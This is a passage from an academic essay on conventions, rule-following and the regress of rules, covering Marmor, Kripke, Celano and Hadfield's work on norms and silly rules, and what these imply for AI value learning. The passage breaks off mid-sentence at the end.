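Marmor describes this more general layer in terms of deep conventions, which answer basic social needs and make surface conventions possible. Surface conventions give deep ones their local form. According to Giudice, the two differ in how closely they respond to basic social needs, how easily they change, whether institutional rules could replace them, and whether one can exist without the other. Rodriguez-Blanco adds that, on Marmor's theory, following a deep convention takes know-how as well as beliefs.

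Marmor counts the norms that determine what it is to play a game as deep. For a competitive game, these might include trying to win, accepting the result, and not treating an opponent's attack as a personal insult. Applied to chess, the four dimensions look roughly like this:

| | Deep: conventions of playing a competitive game | Surface: rules of chess |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to basic needs | They respond directly to needs such as play and rivalry | They serve those needs by supplying one game among many |
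| Resistance to change | They change only as a society's whole way of playing changes | A chess federation could vote to change one |
| Codifiability | People learn them by playing, and a rulebook could not replace them | They fit in a rulebook |
| Dependence | They make chess possible, and people follow them only by playing particular games | They need the practice of playing games, which would survive without chess |

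Even if deep conventions respond to basic needs, Marmor still counts them as conventions because different norms could meet the same needs. A society could meet its need for play with cooperative games, or with contests in which the elders always win. So deep conventions also satisfy the three conditions, including the one about a rival rule.

A deep convention therefore need not be universal. In Marmor's example from art, as Rodriguez-Blanco reports it, Christian religious painting from the Middle Ages to the sixteenth century depicted God's deeds and the stories of the Bible, whereas the Islamic convention was that art should be ornamental and should not represent things. Marmor holds that both conventions served a similar religious purpose. He also suggests that the common-law and continental legal traditions, and feudal and Roman law before them, rest on different deep conventions. Giudice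 finds this suggestion intriguing but underdeveloped.

French judges may therefore not share the deep conventions that a system has learned from English law. Calling a convention deep also doesn't prove that it will last, because slow change is one of the features Marmor uses to identify deep conventions. A system would need historical evidence that a convention had changed slowly before it could classify it as deep.

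Marmor uses both distinctions in his account of the rule of recognition, H. L. A. Hart's name for the practice by which judges and officials identify some sources as law and not others. The practice is conventional because it has alternatives. But a judge applies a statute only partly because other judges do. She also relies on deep conventions about law and, most importantly, on moral reasons for such things as following precedent and applying legislation.

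### The part of morality that is not conventional

Those moral reasons need not themselves be conventional. Marmor assumes that most basic moral requirements have no alternatives that would serve the same purpose. In an interview with Marshall, *The Endless Search for Truth*, he says that the reasons for a rule against torture determine what the rule requires. The reasons for greeting acquaintances, by contrast, leave the form open. No other rule would serve the purpose of the ban on torture, and a person's reason not to torture does not depend on whether others refrain.

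Conventions also shape how people meet moral requirements. The duty to keep promises is not a convention, but how people make promises and carry them out varies by time and place. A handshake might seal a sale in one town, while another town might require a signature. Marmor concludes that the reasons for following moral conventions are typically weak, and that the conventional part makes them weak. A system that followed him would usually put keeping a promise ahead of observing the local form when the two conflict.

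He applies similar reasoning to language. The link between a word's sound and its sense is conventional, but the core literal meaning of many words is not, because the reasons for having those words determine what they must cover. English speakers could have used a different sound for "art", but any word that served the same purpose would have to apply to the same central cases.

If Marmor is right about morality, part of the normative background does not rest on convention and would not change with custom. This would support proposals such as Kazeev and Phan's minimum standards for every AI system, though it would not make those standards easy to learn. People's behaviour is evidence of their conventions, because a convention exists only where people follow it. But the ban on torture would hold even in a society that tortured its prisoners every day, and a system that learned only from that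 society's conduct would wrongly infer that torture was permitted. To avoid this error, the system would need people's considered judgements or some moral reasoning of its own.

### Rodriguez-Blanco's objections

Most of this depends on being able to tell conventional rules from moral ones, and Rodriguez-Blanco argues in *Convención y normatividad* that Marmor's tests fail to do so. She first disputes what the examples of prohibitions show, arguing that "Do not kill" has no alternative because no other action would fulfil a prohibition. Chess has prohibitions too. A rule that bishops may not move horizontally or vertically stops them behaving like rooks, which a rule against jumping would not do. The bishop's rule also seems to have no alternative, yet everyone agrees that it is conventional.

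Marmor could reply that the purpose of the bishop's rule is to make a good game, and that many other rules would do that. The reply works, but it relies on a much broader description of the rule's purpose. If we described the purpose of "do not kill" just as broadly, as letting people live together for example, that rule might have alternatives too.

She also argues that ordinary ethical rules have all the features of deep conventions. Respecting one's friends, for example, takes know-how, responds to a need for lasting bonds, is hard to codify and changes slowly. People practise it through smaller customs, such as keeping quiet about a friend's embarrassments. Yet Marmor does not regard respecting one's friends as a convention.

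To show that a rule for respecting a friend has alternatives, Rodriguez-Blanco describes Amanda, who discovers that her best friend Sofía's boyfriend has repeatedly been unfaithful. Sofía has given up her career for him and is about to marry him. Amanda could show respect for her friend either by telling her or by saying nothing. Marmor might say that these are two ways of following a single rule. Rodriguez-Blanco answers that a rule stated concretely enough always has alternatives. If Amanda's rule is to tell Sofía everything by telephone, a rule of telling her everything by letter would preserve honesty equally well.

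Rodriguez-Blanco quotes the 2007 version of Marmor's definition, which requires only that the same reason would have supported the rival rule. The 2009 version adds that the reason would have supported that rule at least partly because people generally followed it. Amanda's choice fails this test, since what she owes Sofía does not depend on what most people do when they learn of an affair. With this addition, Marmor can therefore exclude her case, and probably many others like it.

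But Rodriguez-Blanco objects to this kind of repair too. She agrees that following a rule because others follow it is intuitively the mark of a convention, but argues that Marmor's own examples lack it. A chess player moves her bishop to attack the king, attacks the king to win, and plays to win because she enjoys it. El Greco painted Christ's sacrifice to bring people closer to God, and it would make no sense for him to say he wanted to paint it "because all the other artists do."

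The 2009 condition requires only that other people's conformity be part of the reason for following a convention, so this objection is less damaging than it looks. El Greco painted for the glory of God, but he could expect a crucifixion to move his viewers partly because generations of painters had taught them how to read such a scene. A chess player enjoys winning, but can win only against someone who moves the bishop the same way.

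Rodriguez-Blanco's last objection is that deep conventions may just be the underlying reasons for surface conventions. Marmor anticipated this and answered that deep conventions are norms, not beliefs, that knowing a norm involves know-how, and that human needs do not determine which norms a group will have. Rodriguez-Blanco replies that reasons for action aren't beliefs either and that ethical rules also take know-how. On his point about needs, she suggests there might be one correct way, not yet identified, to meet a need. There might also be many good ways, but she denies that this would make them arbitrary.

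If the bottom layer consists of reasons that people share, a value-learning system that understood those reasons could work out many local customs from them, much as de Font-Reaulx proposes. If it consists of conventions, the reasons would fit several traditions equally well, and the system would have to learn which tradition it was in. Marmor's examples from art and law favour the second possibility, since a system could not infer from a community's wish to honour God whether its artists painted figures or patterns.

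### What a system could learn from each layer

Surface coordination conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, are the easiest case, because a system can observe the rule and explain it by a wish people would have without it. Deep conventions are harder to learn because they are difficult to codify. The system would have to learn them from how people take part in a practice, including how they correct beginners. A robot could know every rule of chess and still not realise that a parent teaching a six-year-old will often let her take back a terrible move.

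Values that a practice creates raise a different difficulty. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner is playing a game by post, with twenty wooden pieces on a board. Each evening she moves one piece, sometimes takes another off, and leaves the rest alone. The robot doesn't know about the game and infers that she likes the pieces where they are. A week later the game ends, and she tips them all into a box. If the robot is looking for a fixed preference about where the pieces go, her actions are conflicting evidence, and averaging them would suggest that she doesn't much care, although she cared a great deal throughout the game.

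Knowing everything she wanted before she learned chess would not have filled the gap. She may have wanted company, or to beat her brother at something, but many other pastimes could have satisfied those wishes. To explain her behaviour, the robot needs to consider outcomes such as checkmate, which it cannot describe without the rules of chess.

De Font-Reaulx's formula can accommodate this once someone puts winning on the list of outcomes. The value of a move is then mostly its effect on the chance of winning, and winning may have some value for its own sake. But the formula needs the list first, and a list drawn up before chess existed would have left out checkmate. The early proposal in which a designer gives the system a set of possible utility functions has the same limitation. People keep inventing games, art forms and institutions, and each can give them something new to care about.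 No amount of evidence would let the system learn those values until someone, or the system itself, added the new outcomes.

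## The regress of rules and what might end it

In chess, a bishop moves diagonally. A beginner who asks what "diagonally" means can get another rule, that the bishop moves between squares that touch only at a corner. If she then asks what counts as touching, the answer will contain more words that she has to apply. The regress of rules is the problem that if applying a rule always took a further rule, she could never move the bishop.

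The regress matters for value learning because a household robot with a written list of its owner's rules would still have to work out what counts as a "dirty" mug. People manage this without an endless series of rules for applying rules, so something else must guide them, and that looks like a good candidate for the bottom layer of human norms. Quine, Wittgenstein and Kripke gave versions of the argument that prove different things.

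### Quine on agreement, language and logic

It is hard to explain all conventions as agreements, because making an agreement already depends on convention. The entry on convention in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Bertrand Russell's objection that language could not have started by agreement. A "parliament of hitherto speechless elders" could hardly have met and agreed to call a cow a cow, because they would have needed a language to hold the meeting. W. V. Quine asked, "What is convention when there can be no thought of convening?" Hume had already made a similar point about government, arguing that a social contract can't be the origin of all convention because a promise binds people only if they already have a convention that saying "I promise" commits the speaker.

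Quine also used a regress, which goes back to Lewis Carroll, against the idea that logic is true by convention. There are infinitely many logical truths, but people can stipulate only finitely many things. Suppose they stipulate that every sentence of the form "if P, then P" is true. To conclude from this that "if it is raining, then it is raining" is true, someone has to reason that all sentences of this form are true, that this is one of them, and that it is therefore true. That inference already uses logic. People could stipulate a rule that permits it, but agreeing to reason in a certain way doesn't ensure that true premises lead to true conclusions. If they stipulate that they do, they have only added another statement, and they need logic to draw anything from it.

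The argument shows that logic could not have come from explicit stipulation alone, and Russell's objection shows the same about a first language. Neither rules out conventions that people follow without stating them. The philosopher Jared Warren has tried to explain how people could follow rules of inference implicitly.

### Wittgenstein's pupil

Quine's regress concerns where rules come from. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asks how anyone applies a rule they already have. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he is going on in the same way. He has understood the instruction the way people would normally understand "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, 6 up to 3,000."

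The teacher can't correct him by pointing to the earlier numbers, since they fit his understanding as well as hers. She can tell him to do the same thing at every step, but he thinks he already is. Any explanation she gives is one more thing he can interpret in an unusual way. Wittgenstein draws out the paradox that if a rule guides people only through an interpretation, any action will fit the rule under some interpretation and break it under another. Talk of following or breaking the rule then loses its sense.

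He takes this as a reason to reject the assumption about interpretation. He argues that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in what they call following the rule and going against it from case to case. The example shows that interpretation alone cannot settle what counts as following a rule, but it leaves open what else is needed and whether one person could supply it alone.

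### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke sharpened the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her to add 68 and 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic asks how she knows that 125 fits what she meant by "plus" in the past. She might have meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise.

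| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 41 and 12 | 53 | 53 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Every sum she has ever done agrees with both functions. More practice would not help, because the sceptic could raise the threshold from 57 to a million. If an observer initially thought plus was a thousand times more likely than quus, watching her do all 3,249 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56 would not change that ratio.

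She might reply that she learned a method. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. But the sceptic can ask what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the heaps has 57 or more marbles in it, in which case the answer is 5. The method is another rule, so the regress continues.

A better reply is that she was always disposed to answer 125, even before anybody asked. Kripke has two objections. Her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies. She is also disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry, and her meaning is fixed by what she is disposed to answer, then her wrong answers are correct answers for some other function. We can use her dispositions to predict her answers, but we still need an account of what she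 ought to answer.

Kripke showed that a finite record of answers doesn't logically determine which rule produced them. The sceptic's stronger conclusion, that no fact of any kind makes it true that she meant plus, is much more disputed. Some philosophers think a subtler account of dispositions could meet the objections, and others think that meaning plus is a basic fact about her that needs no analysis. Kripke presented the argument as Wittgenstein's and did not endorse it outright.

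### Conventions without agreement

Lewis took up Quine's challenge. In his account of the driving game, drivers settle on a side of the road by following precedent, without meeting to agree on one or sharing a language. This is a good answer to Russell's problem about the elders, because creatures who can't yet talk could still develop a pattern of behavior and come to expect it of one another.

But people can follow a precedent only if they can tell what following it would involve. Lewis discusses a phone call that gets cut off. If both people ring back, they get a busy line, and if both wait, they stay disconnected. Suppose this happened to Ann and Bob once before, when Ann had made the call and she rang back. This time Bob made the call. The precedent could be that the original caller rings back, in which case Bob should ring, or that Ann rings back, in which case she should. The one past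 case fits both rules, much as the woman's past sums fit both plus and quus.

As Celano points out in *Pre-conventions* (2016), Lewis wrote that there are always countless possible analogies between a new case and the old ones. If people did not happen to notice the same ones, Lewis wrote, precedents would be "completely ambiguous and worthless." When a call is cut off, most people assume that the caller should ring back, and this shared assumption makes the precedent useful.

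Celano treats this as an instance of a more general puzzle posed by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman invented predicates such as "bleen", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are blue, and to everything else if it is green. Every blue thing examined so far is also bleen. People still predict that the next one will be blue, and Celano argues that this is because blue is salient to them and bleen isn't. He cites the economist Robert Sugden, who reached a similar view.

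Lewis's account therefore stops Quine's regress but not Wittgenstein's. It explains how people can share a convention without having agreed on it, provided they already see the same new cases as similar to old ones.

### Shared practice

Wittgenstein thinks the regress ends in practice. People learn "table", "ice cream" and "+ 2" from a limited number of examples, while doing things with others who already use them. In a passage from *On Certainty* that Celano quotes, Wittgenstein says that rules leave loopholes and that "the practice has to speak for itself." Giving reasons ends in a way of acting, not in a proposition that strikes people as obviously true.

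Kripke developed this into what he called a sceptical solution. Other people are entitled to say that a child means addition by "+" once her answers agree with theirs often enough, and no private fact in her head is needed to settle the matter. If she then answered 5 to 68 + 57, they would correct her, and if she kept giving such answers, they would stop trusting her to add up a shopping bill.

But the community's record is finite too. There will always be sums nobody has done, so everyone's past answers combined still fit some version of quus. A community differs from a record in that its members usually agree when they reach a new sum. Yet if their agreement is all that makes an answer correct, it is hard to see how they could all be wrong, and surely a whole village could make the same mistake in arithmetic.

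Following John McDowell's reading of Wittgenstein, Celano treats the practice as a set of facts that determines what counts as correct. People acquire the practice by growing up and living with others. He stresses that a group's shared form of life may include repugnant things. A system that learned to apply "respectful" or "fair" exactly as a group did could therefore also learn the group's prejudices.

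Language models seem to have picked up a good deal of this practice from human writing. In the experiment with shared kitchens and dirty mugs, GPT-4.1 rarely went wrong once it had the relevant norms in words, so it evidently did not need endless further rules to apply them.

### Searle's Background

John Searle, whose distinction between regulative and constitutive rules Marmor built on, argued that to apply a rule a person needs what he called the Background, a set of abilities, habits, dispositions and know-how that are not beliefs or intentions. Beliefs, desires and instructions work only because people have the Background.

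Searle imagines someone who stabs the grass with a knife when told to cut it, and runs over the cake with a lawnmower when told to cut that. The word "cut" has the same literal meaning in both instructions, and nothing in that meaning rules out these responses. People get it right because they know how to deal with lawns and cakes. A robot might need the same sort of familiarity, since a longer instruction meant to prevent every such mistake would contain more words that the robot could misapply.

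The Background ends the regress because people don't have to interpret their own abilities. A beginner on skis thinks about an instruction such as "lean forward" and moves jerkily. Searle thinks it more plausible that practice has trained an expert's body to adjust without the instruction than that the expert follows it unconsciously and very fast. A downhill racer doing more than 60 miles an hour makes thousands of small adjustments to terrain that no instruction described, while thinking about winning.

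Searle applies this to institutions as well. People who use money or take part in elections may never have known the rules that define them. Their dispositions are "functionally equivalent" to the rules, meaning that people behave much as they would if they were following the rules. Some of the Background, such as walking upright, is common to every culture, and he calls this the deep Background. Other parts are local, such as eating pigs and cows but not worms and grasshoppers.

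This still leaves open Kripke's question about what the woman ought to answer. An ability explains what somebody does, but a person can be well practised at doing something wrong.

### Celano's pre-conventions

Celano tries to close this gap by arguing that some shared abilities set their own standard of correctness. He first sorts conventions by whether they are explicit or tacit, and by whether reasoning about people's own goals explains them.

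| | Explained by reasoning about goals | Not explained by such reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Contracts, treaties and mutual promises | Open agreements that don't seem to come from rational choice, which Celano sets aside |
| Tacit | Conventions as Hume and Lewis describe them | Learned, automatic, shared ways of doing things, including pre-conventions |

"Tacit" has two senses here. Celano has a tacit belief that his apartment is on the fourth floor, which he seldom thinks about but could state and use in an argument. He also takes it for granted that he is not an earthworm, though it would be odd to say that he has believed this all his life. Pre-conventions are tacit in this second sense. Celano uses the prefix "pre" to mean that they lie in the background of other activities and set limits to them, not that they came earlier in history.

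His main example is the front crawl. Human anatomy limits how people can move through water, but within those limits swimmers could have settled on a somewhat different stroke. An expert's body has learned the correct stroke, and she performs it without consulting anything. A swimmer can get the stroke wrong, and a coach will tell her so, which makes it more than a mere regularity like blinking in bright light, which nobody does incorrectly.

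He argues that the stroke isn't a set of rules either. Someone could recite everything a manual says about it and still be unable to swim. Taste works the same way. Harry learns a list of wines that people with good taste admire, but the list doesn't teach him how to judge other wines, and he chooses disastrously when faced with bottles that aren't on it.

The stroke also partly defines an activity, since someone who moved her arms completely differently would not be swimming the front crawl. Celano says that the stroke would be a constitutive convention in Marmor's sense if it were a set of rules, and he concludes that it is a constitutive convention that is not a rule. Marmor defines every convention as a rule, so if Celano is right, the definition leaves out some of the conventions that people rely on most. A system that tried to learn a practice by reconstructing its rules would miss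 them too.

### What the critics said

The legal theory journal *Revus* published a set of replies to Celano, which Žgur introduced in *Pred-konvencije* (2016). Marco Brigaglia largely agreed with Celano and made the idea more precise. In his terms, people observe a rule when they have it consciously in mind, could put it into words, and weigh whether to follow it. They conform to a norm when they act at once, without any of this, but would sense something wrong if they departed from the pattern. That sense helps keep the pattern going.

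Federico José Arena objected that Celano had left out what makes a convention social. Several colleagues who live in the same block might drive to work by the same route, each so used to it that they sometimes take it by accident on a day off. The habit is learned, automatic and common to all of them, but it isn't a convention, because each would drive that way whatever the others did. In *Exploring the Background*, his reply to the forum, Celano accepted the criticism and adopted Brigaglia's suggestion that each person must behave as they do because the others do. He added that in a pre-convention this "because" is causal and works mainly through imitation. A robot that saw only the morning traffic could not tell whether the route was a shared habit or a pre-convention. It would have to find out whether a new colleague picked up the route from the others.

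Dale Smith questioned the examples. Playing chess well takes know-how that no rulebook contains, but he pointed out that the conventions of chess are still rules. The know-how need not even be shared, since a community could have only one good player. Celano admitted that he had been wrong to suggest that the basic moves were pre-conventions. He still thinks that conventions may govern other parts of expert play, such as how to treat an opponent or manage the clock. Smith was more sympathetic to the example of taste in clothes or art, where convention and know-how are harder to separate.

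He also doubted that Lewis's conventions must rest on pre-conventions. He argued that they do so at most at the start, because once the phone has cut out often enough, people can see that the caller rings back. Celano replied that people extend a precedent to a new case every time, however many precedents they have. Kripke's example supports Celano, because a hundred interrupted calls are still compatible with a rule that the caller rings back for the first hundred calls and waits after that.

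Smith's other complaint is harder to answer. Saying that a pre-convention makes people draw the same analogies may add little to saying that they happen to do so. Celano agreed, and explained that by "pre-convention" he meant the shared tendency itself, not its cause. But then the term names the point where the regress stops without explaining why people converge there. Shared biology may explain some of the convergence, and imitation and training may explain some of the rest.

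José Juan Moreso raised a dilemma about pre-conventions. If they are physical facts, such as pathways in the brain, they can cause people to behave in certain ways but can't make the behaviour right. If they are abstract standards, they can make it right but can't cause anything. Celano answered that abstract things do seem to figure in explanations of what people do. Someone asked to fetch five oranges from the bowl and seven from the fridge comes back with twelve, which is hard to explain without mentioning that 5 + 7 = 12. He compared a "normative fact" to a destructive earthquake, which is one event, not an earthquake plus some destruction. He admitted that the notion is paradoxical and that he has no general theory of it.

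Moreso's dilemma repeats Kripke's objection to dispositions, and Celano has not solved it. He can reply that a critic who demands a further reason why the practice is correct will also want a reason for that reason. If people are ever to follow a rule, the demand has to stop somewhere. This shows that the justifications people give each other must end, but leaves it unclear how a mere fact about what people do could end them.

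### Whether the end of the regress is permanent

If the regress ends in shared practice, then whenever people follow rules, they must share some ways of going on that they don't get from other rules. These need not be the same ways at all times, just as a ship needs somebody at the wheel throughout a voyage but the crew can take turns.

Wittgenstein allows for such change in *On Certainty*. He compares the propositions people take for granted to a riverbed, and the ones they test and revise to the water running over it. Fluid propositions can harden, and hard ones can become fluid again, so that "the river-bed of thoughts may shift." He distinguishes the shifting of the bed from the movement of the water, but says there is no sharp line between them. Part of the bank is hard rock that changes imperceptibly or not at all, and part is sand that the river washes away in one place and deposits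 in another.

When Wittgenstein wrote *On Certainty*, around 1950, one of his examples of a certainty was that nobody had ever been to the moon. That stopped being true in 1969, the year the book was published, when the first astronauts landed there.

The passage is about propositions, so applying it to norms takes a further step, but practices can change in the same way. Before British Columbia switched to driving on the right, experienced drivers there presumably kept left without thinking. For some time afterward they must have had to remind themselves to keep right, until that became automatic too. At each stage they had some settled ways of driving that they did not need to look up. Celano allows for such changes. A convention that people once followed by reasoning can become second nature and turn into a pre-convention, and people can also start to think about something they had taken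 for granted.

Scientists can come to reject even a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hilary Putnam pointed out that physicists introduced the formula for kinetic energy, half the mass times the square of the velocity, as a definition. The formula is false in Einstein's physics. Quine concluded that being conventional is a passing trait, which matters when scientists first adopt a statement but doesn't protect it from later revision.

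There are better reasons to expect the bottom layer to change slowly. People can't easily vote to change norms they can't describe. Brigaglia thinks there are some norms that people can apply but can't put into words, and he calls these the "deep normative background". Changing a practice that many other practices depend on would also be disruptive. If a town began to use "same" in a new way, its laws, recipes and bus timetables would all become unreliable at once.

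But norms that nobody can describe may drift without anybody noticing. If each generation of swimmers copies the last with a slightly higher elbow, the stroke could change a great deal over a century while every swimmer thinks she is copying her teacher. And little depends on many of the practices that end a regress. A new custom about who calls back when a phone call drops, for example, would inconvenience people for a few weeks.

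A stopping point is most plausibly permanent when all human beings share it. Celano notes that the "we" who find the same analogies obvious may be the whole species or only "this or that tribe". A tendency to see blue rather than bleen may well be as old as human vision, and no community is likely to lose it. However, a tendency that all humans have by nature is not a convention. It would last because of biology, even if no rule depended on it. It also settles little, since people with the same eyes and the same sense of number can disagree about whether a mug with a tea stain is dirty.

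Ending the regress therefore gives a value-learning system definite practices to learn from the people around it at a particular time. It does not guarantee that those practices will stay the same, and how long they last is a historical question.

### Constitutive, deep and basic conventions

A convention is basic if it rests on no further convention. Rodrigo Sánchez Brigido, another of Celano's critics, uses the related phrase "basic normative fact" for facts that make it possible to apply rules or concepts. He warns that a belief about what is correct doesn't become basic just because someone has stopped thinking about it. Arena makes a similar distinction. Driving without thinking about it frees a driver to work the radio, but one can work a radio without driving. Talking to someone is impossible without background assumptions about what words mean, and only this second kind of dependence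 could end a regress.

A pre-convention such as the front crawl may therefore not be basic, since hardly anything else depends on it. A better candidate is a group's habit of counting certain past cases as the relevant ones, when another group could have counted different ones. Marmor's deep conventions could also be basic, but on his account they need not be, because one deep convention might depend on another. The three categories overlap, and the table gives typical cases.

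| | Constitutive convention | Deep convention | Basic convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The rules of chess | The conventions of playing a competitive game | A local habit of seeing some past cases, and not others, as precedents |
| What it rests on | A group taking up the practice, often with deep conventions beneath it | Basic social needs, which several different norms could meet | No other convention, only training, imitation and human biology |
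| Is it arbitrary? | Yes, because the group could have taken up another practice | Yes, within the limits that the need sets | Only where another group could have gone on differently |
| Can people write it down? | Usually, though not the front crawl if Celano is right | Poorly, because people learn it by taking part | Never completely, because readers would need a shared way of applying the description |
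| How it changes | By decision, or by gradual changes in play | Slowly, along with the wider practice | By unnoticed drift, or after people become aware of it and question it |
| How it shows in behaviour | In actions that make sense only within the practice, such as giving up a queen to win | In what many games have in common and in how people correct beginners | In the way people agree about new cases without looking for another rule |

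## Norms as group practices that keep changing

If rules rest on what people in a group do, a norm lasts only as long as people keep following it. In *Alignment is social*, Gillian Hadfield (2025) argues that AI developers overlook this. She says they treat values as something stored in a written document, or as something in people's heads that developers can collect by asking people which of two answers is better. In her view, norms and values are the equilibrium of a group's behaviour, so an AI system has to learn to interpret that behaviour and keep interpreting it.

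### How a group holds a norm in place

Hadfield calls any scheme that labels actions acceptable or unacceptable "normative". The members of a group have to apply roughly the same labels and act on them even when someone else is the victim. Suppose a colleague leaves the milk out overnight in an office kitchen, and people grumble, including some who may not even drink milk. Each grumbles partly because she expects the others to agree, and she may get odd looks if she defends the offender. As in Lewis's driving game, nobody gains by changing alone. But if enough people stopped grumbling, the rest would have less reason to grumble, and the norm could disappear even though everyone still preferred fresh milk.

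Many models of norms focus on what an agent should do. Hadfield thinks they should also predict what people will punish, because punishment maintains the norm.

Groups also need a way to label things nobody has done before. At first people probably talked it over around a fire. Larger and more varied groups turned to elders, and later to courts and legislatures. Hadfield counts all of these as institutions, including the conversation about the milk, because such conversations have their own rules. The elders have authority because everybody knows that everybody else will look to them when deciding what to punish.

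These institutions have to keep norms steady enough for people to rely on one another. One person can spend all day collecting water only if she trusts whoever collects the berries to share them. But the norms also have to change when newcomers arrive or the group moves somewhere new. Hadfield argues that groups whose institutions managed both did better than their rivals, which helped those institutions spread. This history is plausible, but Hadfield doesn't test it in the talk.

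Hadfield concludes that AI systems need normative competence, the ability to work out from interaction which norms a group enforces, and to follow them. People already have this ability, and she thinks any of her listeners could join a human community anywhere, at any point in history, and figure out its norms. To show why a list of norms is a poor substitute, she gives the example of an image generator whose developers have taught it that showing only white men is bad, and which then has to draw German soldiers in 1943. A human illustrator would know what the client wanted or would ask. The client might be a history professor or Lin-Manuel Miranda, who cast actors of colour as America's founders in *Hamilton*.

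A member of Hadfield's audience suggested that each person must have a mental model of these institutions, and that developers could extract it. Hadfield agreed that people have such models, but replied that a copy goes out of date, as it would have when mask-wearing norms changed during the COVID pandemic. This is a good argument against learning norms only once, but a weaker one against learning from individuals, since developers could ask them again.

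### Contracts that outside norms complete

Hadfield's earlier work on contracts explains why even a clear instruction depends on the group. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that contracts between people are "usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete" because they don't specify what to do in every situation.

The worker carrying boxes walks around the vase because law and custom supply what Hadfield calls an implied term. Suppose the direct route would earn her an extra $2 but carry a one-in-ten chance of breaking the vase, with consequences she would pay $100 to avoid. Its expected value would be $2 − 0.1 × $100 = −$8. The robot counts only the $2 gain. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build systems that can fill in the expected loss as she does.

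Hadfield makes the same point about constitutional AI, a method in which developers train a model on a written set of principles. A national constitution uses open phrases such as "due process" so that it can survive centuries of change. It works only because there are courts, rules about evidence, and a procedure for when nine judges disagree. Language models can now apply many stated norms easily, as the experiment with the dirty mugs showed, so the objection matters most when people disagree. They then need a process they accept as settling the question, even if a model can interpret the document better.

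### What silly rules are for

Groups also enforce rules with no obvious use. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit, and silly if it doesn't, as with many dress codes. Silly rules can still mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke both the feathers and the shafts, and keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used 9, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. A system that used inverse reinforcement learning to work out what makes an arrow fly well might leave the feathers unsmoked, which would break Awá rules.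 One man uses bright feathers and makes his shafts far longer than usual. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

The researchers suggest that silly rules give people more chances to see whether anyone is still enforcing the rules. To test this, they simulated groups of 100 agents, with 1,000 groups for each combination of settings. Some agents were punishers, who always punished violations, and the others never did. In each round, the agents paired up, one as the potential victim and the other as a bystander. An outsider then broke the rule unless the bystander was a punisher. The victim gained 1 if the outsider complied with an important rule and lost 1 otherwise, but got 0 either way under a silly rule. Signaling that they would punish slightly reduced punishers' payoffs. An agent could leave the group before any round and get 0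 from then on.

If 60 per cent of agents are punishers, the victim in an important interaction can expect 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the group is worth belonging to if signalling reduces this payoff only slightly. If only 40 per cent are punishers, she can expect −0.2 and should leave. The agents knew the rules but had to estimate the share of punishers from the bystanders they met. Silly interactions were added to the important ones, so if nine interactions in ten were silly, an agent met ten bystanders for every important interaction.

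| | True share of punishers | What agents believed at the start | Effect of having more silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled group | 60% | 60%, with confidence | Groups shrank and collapsed more often, because of the cost of signalling |
| Shaken confidence | 60% | 60%, with little confidence | When signalling was cheap, more groups survived |
| Real decline in enforcement | 40% | 60%, with little confidence | When signalling was cheap, groups collapsed sooner |

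An agent's initial belief worked like a tally of bystanders she had already met. In a settled group, the tally was 30 punishers to 20 non-punishers, so meeting another non-punisher lowered her estimate of the share of punishers only from 60 to 59 per cent. In a shaken group, the tally was 1.2 to 0.8, so one non-punisher lowered it from 60 to 40 per cent. After a few unlucky meetings, she could leave a group that was worth staying in. Silly interactions gave her more evidence without the risk of losing a point. When 90 per cent of interactions were silly, about three-quarters of the shaken groups survived roughly 250 important interactions per agent, with 50 members on average. Among groups with fewer silly rules, those that survived lost most of their members first.

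The researchers also count the faster collapse in the last row as a benefit, since agents left a group that no longer benefited them. But both benefits depend on signalling having little effect on payoffs. If each signal reduces a punisher's payoff by 0.02, signalling in ten interactions reduces it by 0.2, which is as much as a victim can expect to gain from one important interaction.

The simulation shows that apparently pointless rules can help people judge whether enforcement is still reliable. It doesn't show where rules come from or how they change, because the researchers fixed both the rules and which agents were punishers. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) went further by having agents learn to comply and punish through reinforcement learning. Researchers now also use silly rules to test language models, as in *Reading the Room* (2026),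 which invents 48 norms for models to learn from a community's debates.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a value-learning system needs to tell silly rules from important ones. Silly rules can vary between places for no reason, while important rules probably vary only for a reason. A system that missed the difference would expect dress codes to be as widespread as rules against dangerous driving. It would also be equally willing to break either kind of rule in an emergency, when it should let the arrows go cold and help the injured hunter. The researchers leave open what would happen if many machines, such as self-driving cars, ignored silly rules. People might then lose some of the evidence they use to judge whether others still care about the important ones.

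### The theory of appropriateness

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), a group based mainly at Google DeepMind, develop a broader theory of how people follow norms. They model a person as something like a large language model that acts by predicting how a pattern continues. The person in effect asks, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"

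Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, illustrate this with Alice, who sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she probably eats the banana. The model never assigns a value to either fruit.

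They define three terms on this basis:

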